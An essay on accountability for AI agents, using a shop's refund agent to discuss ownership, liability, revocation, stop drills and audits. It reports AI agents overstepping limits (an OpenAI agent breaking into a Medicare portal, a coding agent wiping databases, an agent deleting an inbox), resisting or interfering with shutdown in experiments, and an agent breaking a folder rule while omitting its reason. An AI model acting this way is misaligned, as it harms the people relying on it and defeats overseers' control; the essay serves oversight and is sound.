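### Blame that falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

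In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Operators had shut off pumps that would have helped cool it, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in an important tank, so the operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running. Elish concludes that the operators lacked both the information and the authority to fix the problems.

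In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking down, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber.

The operators in these cases did make mistakes, as Elish acknowledges for Three Mile Island, but it was unfair that people with more control over the system escaped most of the blame. Elish picked famous accidents and studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so the cases don't show how common this is. In one of them, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. That case involved overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, which became public in the 1980s, nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had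 already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident makes headlines at once, which is a reason to decide who is responsible for a system before anything goes wrong.

The shop could easily create a moral crumple zone by trying to be careful. Suppose it had one employee approve all 2,000 refunds in an eight-hour shift. She would have about 14 seconds for each, too little time to examine a photograph and look up earlier claims. But her name would be on every approval, so she would be the obvious person to blame for missing a forgery.

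### Accepting responsibility in advance

Matthias's argument is weakest in its second step. Keller can't predict which forged photograph will fool the agent, but he knows that some will. In negligence law, that knowledge often suffices. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it comes about. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk, so it doesn't excuse ignoring that risk.

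Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He argues that statistics can't settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, this doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. He is right that an error rate doesn't show whose fault one wrong refund is, but Keller knows more than an error rate. As long as the harness works, the agent can't release more than 1,000 euros in any ten minutes, whatever the model does. Keller can also refuse to deploy the agent, lower the limit or stop the agent. He therefore has knowledge and control of the total loss, which is what he accepts responsibility for, but not of the individual refund.

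Keller can do this only if he genuinely accepts responsibility. If the finance director imposes the agent over his objections, Keller's signature is weak evidence that he accepted responsibility, and the director should be the accountable owner. Nor can anyone knowingly accept responsibility for an agent if nobody can say how much damage it might do. This applies to an agent that can delete the customer database, until the shop restricts its access.

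Keller can be responsible for the agent without being to blame for everything it does. If the agent pays for a forgery that would have fooled any expert, Keller should explain what happened, see that the accounts are corrected and decide whether to change the rules, but nobody deserves punishment. So Matthias's gap remains where blame is concerned. As he notes, societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through insurance. The shop can likewise set aside money for forgeries.

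Many apparent gaps in responsibility also exist simply because an organisation never gave anyone the job. This was partly true of Three Mile Island and of a recent incident in Australia.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Nobody had told it to. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of this timeline from emails and text messages that a minister released in November:

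| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal, Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 1 |
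| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 4 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 17 |

Other reports put the break-in on 18 June and OpenAI's discovery on 11 August, perhaps only because of the time difference.

The portal stayed open for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what had happened and about 29 more to tell anyone, and the agency then took five to confirm the problem and act. The 29-day delay would have been the easiest to avoid, because OpenAI already knew of a weakness that a criminal could also have used. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have found out without the email.

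Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also said that people saw "a technical situation" and so contacted technical staff rather than ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both reasons are understandable, but they suggest that nobody at OpenAI had the task of warning the victim within a fixed time.

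Services Australia had a similar problem. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours. Four days later the agency rated the incident low-impact, and the news took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now warns affected parties even when it doesn't fully understand an incident, and that an alarm goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI had just alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. If the company's account is accurate, much of the earlier delay came from how OpenAI had organised its work rather than from the nature of AI. The cause of the break-in itself is less clear, because OpenAI hadn't foreseen it but had chosen to run an agent with internet access and without its usual safeguards.

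After the hearing, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only recommends that officials consider a duty to report incidents immediately, and sets no rule or start date. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) presented the government's acceptance as creating that duty.

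### Who may decide what

The shop can avoid most of these problems by settling the following before it deploys the refund agent:

1. Name one accountable owner, who agrees to the role and could have refused it.
2. List who may approve, change, pause, stop and restart, and who must.
3. Give these people the information and access they need.
4. Name deputies for every hour the agent runs.
5. Build the limits of each person's authority into the software.
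6. Trace every agent's authority back to a person.
7. Agree with the other companies involved on who does the rest.

For the refund agent, the list of decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | Who must take it, and when | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide a claim above the agent's 50-euro limit | Refund staff, up to 500 euros | The person handling the case | The message, the photographs, earlier claims and enough time to read them |
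| Change the refund rules or limits | Keller, together with the finance director | Keller, if the hourly samples keep showing the same error | Test results for the new rule |
| Change the model, its instructions or the harness | Head of engineering, with Keller's consent | Head of engineering, before the provider retires a version | Results of refund and stop tests on the new version |
| Pause the agent | Anyone on the refund team | Shift leader, after an unexplained alarm | A pause button on every screen |
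| Stop the agent | Keller, the shift leader or the on-call engineer | Shift leader, if money is leaving against the rules | Their own login to the stop control, which also works from home |
| Restart the agent | Keller or the finance director | Nobody | The cause of the stop and the list of unfinished refunds |
| Warn outsiders of a fault | Keller or the finance director | Keller, within 24 hours, even if facts are missing | Emergency contacts at the other companies and the authorities |

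The table separates "may" from "must" because permission alone isn't enough. At Davis station, anyone could have pressed the escalator's stop button, but nobody was assigned to do it. Nobody has a duty to restart the agent, because a person with that duty would feel pressure to do it too early. The shop itself chose the 24 hours for a warning. If a fault exposes personal data, EU law generally gives the shop 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

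If only Keller can order a stop and Keller can be reached 95% of the time, there are about 438 hours a year when nobody can order one. One equally reachable deputy reduces this to about 22 hours, and two reduce it to about one hour. These figures assume that their absences are unrelated, but all three may be away at Christmas or depend on the same phone network. A rota with one person on duty at all times is safer than a list of people who can usually be reached.

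The table must also match the permissions in the software. If the table lists the shift leader as allowed to stop the agent but the stop control accepts only an engineer's password, she cannot stop it. The opposite risk is just as common in a small company, where an engineer may be able to raise the refund limit alone although nobody gave him that right. The shop should export the actual permissions and compare them with the table line by line. The software should block important changes until both people have confirmed them.

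### Tracing an agent's authority to a person

Keller authorises the refund agent to pay up to 50 euros, and the refund agent uses a second agent to examine photographs. The second agent should receive only the permissions it needs for that task, which do not include permission to pay. Keller is also responsible for the second agent's mistakes, because its authority comes from him.

Blycha and colleagues note that common technical standards for agents can establish that an agent exists and that a system has authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, together with machine-readable legal terms that software checks before each action. They list practical testing among their open questions, so it is too early to say whether this would work. A single shop can get most of the benefit by keeping its own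 list of agents with an owner for each.

The list needs updating when people leave. If Keller resigns, the company's authorisation of the agent probably remains legally valid, but nobody would be responsible for the agent. The shop can link the agent's permissions to its staff records, so the agent pauses unless a successor accepts responsibility before Keller's last day.

### Dividing duties between companies

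Suppose the shop bought the agent from a provider and sends its refunds through a payment company, which here acts as the platform. Each controls something the others can't see. The provider knows when it changes the model, the shop knows its refund rules, and the payment company knows where the money went. A contract can assign duties accordingly:

| Duty | Provider | Shop | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
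| Changes | Gives 14 days' notice of a new model version and keeps the old one running | Tests the new version on its own cases before switching | Gives notice of changes to its refund service |
| Stop | Stops its hosted agent when the shop asks | Decides when to stop | Refuses the agent's refunds when the shop asks |
| Records | Hands over version records within a day | Keeps the log | Supplies the ledger and reference numbers |
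| Warnings | Calls the shop's duty phone within an hour of finding a fault | Tells the other companies and affected customers | Calls the duty phone about unusual refunds |

Suppose the provider switches to a new model version without notice at 18:00 on a Friday. The new version accepts photographs of old scratches as proof of damage. The agent makes 40 wrong refunds an hour, averaging 40 euros each. Staff are supposed to check a sample at 19:00 but skip the check, and nobody notices the problem until 19:30. By then the shop has lost 2,400 euros.

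The shift leader stops the agent without waiting to learn which company caused the fault. Keller, as the owner, answers to the customers and to the shop's management for the whole incident. The provider's contact answers to Keller for the unannounced change. The contract determines who pays. It might make the provider bear losses from an unannounced change up to the shop's next scheduled check. The provider would then pay 1,600 euros for the first hour, and the shop would pay 800 euros for the half hour after the check it skipped.

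Without such a clause, the provider could blame the shop for failing to check, and the shop could reply that it had no reason to expect a new model. Both would be right, so the dispute could easily cost more than the refunds.

### What the law decides regardless

The shop's table and contracts don't bind its customers, and naming Keller doesn't normally make him pay in the company's place.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, as Blycha and colleagues note. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few companies would want to rely on the airline's argument now.

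A California law, AB 316, has ruled out a similar defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that others share the fault. Matthias's responsibility gap is therefore not a defence in itself, but a court can still consider what the defendant could have known.

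The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive can hold a manufacturer liable even if it wasn't at fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court may presume one or both if technical complexity makes them too difficult to prove. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

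This partly answers Matthias, since it settles who pays without finding anyone to blame. But the directive only entitles people to compensation for death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It wouldn't cover the shop's mistaken refunds or a refund that a customer never received. It could apply if a defective agent erased a customer's private photographs. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Some states may be late, so a company should check the national law where it sells.

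Providers can also face claims in other ways. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a provider of software for screening job applicants had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The court did not decide whether the claim was true. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

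It remains an open question whether deployers should also pay for harm when they are not at fault. Blycha and colleagues fear that companies would avoid using agents if they could not manage or insure the risk. This concern is reasonable when nobody can estimate the damage an agent might do, but it is weaker for the refund agent, because an insurer can calculate a premium from the agent's limits.

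### Revoking authority as a legal act

When the shop stops the agent, it also withdraws the agent's authority to act for the shop. Blycha and colleagues call such a withdrawal a "legal kill switch". The withdrawal needs its own procedure because it may take legal effect at a different time from the technical stop.

Under the law on human agents, a company that dismisses a salesman can remain bound by deals he makes afterwards with customers who had no reason to know of the dismissal. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so these rules may not apply to it directly. But people who rely on its messages are in much the same position as the salesman's customers, and a court might well protect them too.

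A revocation should therefore state who ordered it, which agents and powers it covers, and when it takes effect. The shop should send it to everyone who acts on the agent's instructions and record when each of them received it. In the earlier example, the payment service went on accepting a revoked access token, which could have cost 55,000 euros. The payment company would bear that loss if the contract says that a revocation takes effect on receipt, but the shop would bear it if the contract gives the payment company an hour to react. The parties should agree on this in advance, because neither will want to accept the loss afterwards.

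Revocation generally doesn't cancel earlier commitments. If the agent told a customer at 14:00 that the shop had approved her refund, the shop may still owe her the money even though the gate now blocks the payment. Staff would then have to pay her by hand. Restarting the agent should require a new authorisation from Keller or the finance director, so that automatic token renewal can't restore the agent's authority.

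### Testing the assignment

A tester can check the table by handing an employee a log entry and asking who is responsible for it. She measures how long the employee takes to name someone, then how long that person takes to answer the phone. The shop might allow five minutes for each. Without the limit on total refunds, a runaway agent could pay out up to 10,000 euros in those ten minutes, so refund staff may pause it without asking anyone.

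The tester should choose difficult entries, such as a duplicate payment, a mistake by the photograph agent or a refund made just after the provider changed the model. Two employees from different teams should answer separately. If they name different people, or name a department, the assignment has failed, even if both answered immediately. Twenty entries are too few to estimate how often staff answer incorrectly, but usually enough to reveal a line missing from the table.

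The tester then repeats the exercise with Keller absent, preferably at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. She asks him beforehand not to warn his deputies, answer his phone or help in any other way. A deputy who says "I'd have to check with Keller" lacks, in practice, the authority the table gives her.

Each person authorized to stop the agent should stop it on the test system, using their own login and from wherever they would normally be. Calling an engineer to press the button for them doesn't count. The tester should also have someone without authority try to raise the refund limit and restart the agent, and both attempts must fail.

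The tester can find moral crumple zones by mixing 20 forged claims into the cases that staff decide on an ordinary day. If an employee catches only six, the other 14 would have gone out with her approval, and the shop can't fairly blame her for them unless she had enough time and information to catch them. If she didn't, the shop should give her more of both, or Keller should openly accept the remaining errors as a consequence of the process.

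The contacts at other companies need testing too. The tester calls the provider's emergency number at the weekend and measures how long it takes to reach a person who can stop the hosted agent. An automatic reply doesn't count, because it shows only that the message arrived. OpenAI's email arrived within seconds, but nobody read it for a day and a half.

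## Running the full drill and deciding on release

The shop can pass separate tests of its stop command, log and staff and still be unable to control its refund agent. A stop test begins when the tester gives the command, so it doesn't measure how long staff would take to give it. A phone test confirms that the right person answers a given number, but during a real fault somebody has to find that number first. A log that lets an outsider reconstruct events in an afternoon may not help an employee who has two minutes to decide.

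*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military systems, argues that a test should include detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the intervention and confirming its effect.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes giving AI agents no access until they pass such a test. In a "stand-down drill", an organisation tells its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they can no longer reach its systems and are no longer doing anything. The article applies this to any organisation considering AI agents, but especially to national security and critical infrastructure.

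The proposal calls for organisations to be sure that agents will obey an order to stop, but no one can promise that. None of the seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested stopped every time. However, the drill checks whether the agents still have access, which the shop can cut off at the gate whether or not they obey. Agents without any access have nothing to stop, so the shop can give them test accounts before the drill.

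A buyer could write the drill into the purchase contract. Eurasia Review proposes that contractors show what happens when an input becomes unreliable, an outside service fails or an operator withdraws permission halfway through a task. The buyer's programme office would measure how long it takes to withdraw authority from the whole system and report the configuration and workload used for each result.

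### How to run the drill

Before release the agent has no real customers, so the tester replays old refund conversations from test accounts whose payment cards belong to the shop. The money comes back to the shop, but every refund goes through the real gate and appears in the payment company's real ledger. The staff on duty are the ones who would be on duty after release.

The finance director approves the drill and tells one contact at the payment company, because otherwise somebody might report a crime or freeze the shop's account. The tester can end the drill at any moment, and she ends it anyway if the losses reach 5,000 euros. It then goes as follows:

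1. She starts realistic work. Several copies of the refund agent handle claims while another agent examines photographs and a program sends confirmation emails. Some refunds are waiting for approval and others are scheduled for later.
2. She introduces a fault without telling the operators.
3. She measures separately how long they take to notice, to decide, to reach someone who may stop the agent, and to stop it.
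4. She counts the refunds, emails and database changes that still occur after the stop, using the records of the systems that receive them. She continues until the last scheduled refund would have gone out.
5. She gives the log to someone who took no part and asks that person to rebuild the events.
6. She asks several employees separately who answers for the wrong refunds, then asks the person they name to explain what happened.
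7. The staff find the cause, clear the list of unfinished refunds and restart the agent.

The fault should stay below the automatic limits. A refund of 60 euros would trigger the stop by itself, so the drill would not test the staff. The tester could, for example, repeatedly submit a forged photograph that the photograph agent is known to accept, with small changes each time.

The drill should include the restart because recovery can take much longer than stopping. A coding agent wiped the databases of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that the company had no access to its reservation system for more than 30 hours. Restoring the data from a three-month-old backup took over three days and left significant gaps. The agent did the damage in seconds, so a faster stop would hardly have helped, but a rehearsed recovery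 would have revealed that the backup was old.

Restarting in stages limits the damage if the staff have misunderstood the cause. After withdrawing Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic trained a filter to block the known way around the model's safeguards. It then restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July. Perez points out that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of reopening. The shop could first let the agent look up orders, then let it pay refunds that staff approve, and restore its normal limits after a day without incidents.

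### A drill in which the stop works and the release fails

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop has decided beforehand that a fault may cost at most 1,000 euros before it ends. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the tester starts submitting two forged 40-euro claims a minute, and the agent pays them all. That comes to 800 euros in ten minutes. The few genuine refunds at night don't push the total over the 1,000-euro limit, so no automatic stop occurs.

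At that rate the shop has 12.5 minutes. It allows 12 and divides them among the steps.

| Measurement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time to decide | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time to reach someone who may stop the agent | 5 minutes | **25 minutes** |
| Time for that person to log in and order the stop | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Stop time | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
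| Refunds and emails after the stop time | None | None |
| Refunds in the ledger that an outsider can rebuild from the log | All 70 | All 70 |
| Employees who name the same accountable owner | All 3 | All 3 |
| Time to a safe restart | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Loss from forged claims | 1,000 euros | **2,400 euros** |

The night clerk noticed an alarm within three minutes and soon saw that the agent was repeatedly paying claims for the same cracked kettle. She wasn't allowed to stop it. The shift leader had gone home at ten, and Keller, the accountable owner, was asleep with his phone off. The rota named an engineer who had swapped shifts on Friday. By the time the clerk found the right engineer, 25 minutes had passed and the agent had paid 50 more forged claims.

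In the separate phone test, this engineer had answered in under a minute because the tester already had her number. The full drill failed because for half an hour nobody who could stop the agent knew that it needed to be stopped, even though the technical stop worked, the log was complete and everyone knew that Keller was responsible for the result.

The shop may reasonably decide after the drill that a loss of 2,400 euros is acceptable, but it should then change its limit openly and have Keller and the finance director sign the change. Otherwise the shop could ignore the limit again at the next drill. An average can also hide a drill that exceeded the limit. If four drills took 5, 5, 6 and 30 minutes, the average would be 11.5 minutes, which is within the limit, even though the 30-minute drill lost more than twice the accepted amount.

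### What to do after a failed drill

The shop could refuse to release the agent at all. That is the right choice if the tester finds refunds that bypass the gate, or if nobody can explain what happened, because the shop then can't say how large the next loss might be. Here everyone understands the cause, so a permanent refusal would be excessive.

The shop could release the agent with read-only access. The agent would look up orders, examine the claim and suggest a decision, and staff would pay the refund. Customers would still get faster answers, and a forged photograph would have to fool a person as well. But an agent that can both read the customer database and send messages can still leak the data, so the shop should remove the email tool too.

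Lowering the caps would let the agent keep paying. If it could release only 250 euros in any ten minutes, a 30-minute delay would cost at most 1,000 euros, because no more than four 250-euro payments fit in that time. This cap would block many honest customers during the day, but it would rarely matter at night.

The remaining option is to repair the fault and repeat the drill. The shop can give the night clerk authority to stop the agent, with her own login, and take the rota directly from the system where engineers swap shifts. If she then acts as quickly as before, the forged claims cost about 400 euros. She may sometimes stop the agent without good reason, but at three in the morning this delays only a few refunds.

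I would release the agent with read-only access now, make the repair and repeat the whole drill with a different fault. The whole drill is needed, not just the phone call, because the clerk's new login changes the stop control. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky likewise recommends that broadband companies repair any failure before expanding permissions, then expand them carefully once a test succeeds.

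A drill may produce no clear result, for example because the payment company's records arrive incomplete. Eurasia Review calls control "unverified" in such cases and puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to keep the system running. The shop should therefore treat an unclear result as a reason to withhold payment access, even though it doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

### How drills mislead

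An idle system is easy to stop, but stopping it doesn't test whether queued work, such as refunds, is cleared too. Tsipursky suggests having the agent make several harmless changes, with an account update queued and a message to a contractor pending, and withdrawing its permission halfway through.

Testing a single agent can mislead because the stop may miss work that one agent has passed to another, and agents may behave differently when others are present. Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested whether 17 models would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, the models interfered in 38.3% of the runs with several agents and 8.4% of the control runs. These were controlled experiments, so the rates may not apply to a refund desk.

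Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a related experiment at the security company Check Point. An agent needed a file from a forbidden folder to finish a report, and could read updates from ten teammates, whose messages the researchers had written. When no teammate changed course, the agent opened the folder in 44% of runs. When it saw eight of them reverse their position, it opened the folder in 98%. Direct arguments for breaking the rule instead reduced violations from 33% to between 9% and 17%. Check Point sells security products and tested one scenario, which it had tuned so the agent began undecided. Still, a tester who had watched this agent work alone would have badly underestimated how often it broke the rule.

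If staff know the date of a drill, someone will correct the rota the day before and keep a phone on the table, which hides problems with staffing and response. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness checklist whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The shop can tell its staff that a drill will take place some time in the next three months, so that they know such tests are normal but still have to treat each alarm as real.

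An alarm also doesn't help if nobody takes it seriously. SANS's *SEC536*, a course description, quotes a security team that survived a four-day attack by an AI agent: "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level." The tester should therefore measure the time to notice from the start of the fault until a person understands that something is wrong. Starting or stopping the clock at the alarm would make the shop look faster than it is.

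The agent's own report is the weakest evidence. In Laurmaa's experiment, the agent committed more than 400 violations and never mentioned its teammates as a reason. A control panel can also mislead, because it may turn green when the stop command is sent, whether or not the agent has stopped. Tsipursky would have someone check independently that the credentials no longer work, that delegated tasks have ended and that the logs recorded both.

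Even if the shop passed ten drills in a row, the sample would be so small that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Drills are useful for finding broken connections, such as the outdated rota, but they are a poor way to measure how rare failures are.

### When to repeat the drill

A drill's results apply only to the system and staff that took part in it. Eurasia Review lists a new model, an added tool, an expanded permission and a change in delegation as reasons to reassess a system before its authority grows. The shop should also reassess the system when suppliers or staff change.

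| Change | What might go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent combines actions in new ways, or makes mistakes that the alarms don't recognise | Full drill |
| New tool | The tool reaches an effect without passing through the gate | Stop test for the tool, then the full drill |
| Higher limit or wider permission | The same delay costs more | Exposure calculation, then the full drill |
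| New payment company or model provider | A revocation takes effect later, or nobody knows the emergency number | Full drill, including calls to the supplier |
| Another agent that can receive delegated work | The stop doesn't reach it | Full drill with all agents running |
| New staff or a new rota | Nobody on duty can stop the agent | Phone test, at night and at the weekend |

If each drill took a week, the shop would soon stop updating its agent or, more likely, stop holding drills. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes that teams reuse evidence about controls they have already checked rigorously and concentrate on what is different. It doesn't specify which findings teams can safely reuse. For the refund agent, a new model version doesn't change the mathematics of the log, so the tester needn't repeat every tampering test, but she should repeat any test that depends on the agent's behaviour or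 on people. A full drill every three months would also catch changes nobody reported, such as a password an engineer added during an emergency.

### Self-certification and independent audit

When the shop certifies itself, its own staff run the drill and declare that the agent has passed. They know the system well, can read all its code and can hold a drill whenever they like. But they also know which result their managers want. They tend to share the assumptions of the people who built the system, so they may not think to check the payment company's website for refunds that bypass the gate.

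Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, concealed losses of about £827 million. He ran the bank's trading in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) recounts that an internal audit had flagged these weaknesses a year earlier, but management didn't act promptly. So someone other than the person it describes must keep the record, and somebody must also be able to insist that weaknesses are fixed.

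An independent auditor can do this if a customer, insurer or regulator requires her approval. She can also compare the shop with other companies. But she visits rarely and sees only what she has access to. A folder of successful drills proves little if she can't tell how many unsuccessful ones the shop left out. She needs at least:

- the payment company's ledger, directly from the payment company
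- the log, and the fingerprints that outsiders hold
- the exact model version, software and permissions in use
- the right to order a stop at a time she chooses
- private interviews with the people on the rota, including at night
- the results of every drill, with the repairs that followed

OpenAI restricted what its outside investigators could run and publish. An auditor should agree on such limits before she starts and state them next to her conclusion, because readers will otherwise assume that she saw everything.

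In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues set out a three-part general scheme for highly automated systems whose failure could have serious consequences. Developers and operators assess the risks before they put a system into use, and revise the assessment if the system changes. The system keeps an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can examine failures and near misses. The system also follows the rules of each place and industry where it operates, and national oversight boards for each industry settle doubtful cases.

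Auditors would check all this against rules and find it either compliant or non-compliant. The scheme follows the example of financial accounting. When the United States introduced common accounting principles in 1973, its securities regulator required listed companies to adopt them within 18 months, and investors now largely trust audited accounts. The scheme would also give insurers data to set prices.

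Pass-or-fail rules work very well for a stop, but less well for judging whether a clerk had enough information to spot a forgery. A weak rule can also produce a worthless pass, since almost any system would satisfy "the agent has a kill switch". Falco and colleagues acknowledge that fraud can defeat financial audits, as it did at Enron. The comparison with financial audits is also weak because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may not want to lose the client.

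For a small shop, an annual audit could easily cost more than the losses it prevents. Auditing the provider makes more sense, because its agent may serve thousands of shops and all of them can use the result. Buyers can demand this. Observer recommends contracts that give buyers independent test results relevant to their own use, evidence after an incident and the right to suspend the system while the vendor fixes it. Independent auditors already check companies against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft helped to develop. But each shop still has to test its own permissions and rota, because the provider's auditor has never seen them.

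Insurers may have more influence than individual buyers. Observer points out that insurers made a second login step a condition of cyber insurance, and companies that wanted to stay insured introduced it. Insurers could require a recent drill in the same way.

### What companies have published

No company appears to have published the results of a full drill in stopping a deployed agent, including the time taken to notice, decide and stop and a count of later effects. Independent evidence on such drills is therefore missing, and the available figures come mainly from surveys by companies that sell monitoring or security products. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a WanAware survey in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. These answers are opinions about what would happen,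 and a drill might well contradict them.

A few unplanned stops give some idea of real response times. On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking skills. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. That hour excludes the time it took to notice the transfers, which may have been longer. The institute found no real-world harm, but an hour would be far too long for a refund agent that can pay out 1,000 euros every ten minutes.

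An agent used by Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, began to delete her entire inbox and carried on despite many attempts to stop it. By her account, which the America First Policy Institute repeats, she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down. A drill from wherever she normally used the agent might have shown her that she couldn't stop it from there.

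Such stories reach the public only when someone chooses to tell them. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent significantly breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight without instructions from anyone. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that there is still no common international record of these failures and near misses. Falco and colleagues had proposed a public, anonymous database of accidents and near misses. Failed drills would be worth adding because they show where control breaks down before a customer loses money. Companies might share them more willingly than real accidents, though a provider may still fear that a competitor will quote its failures to customers.
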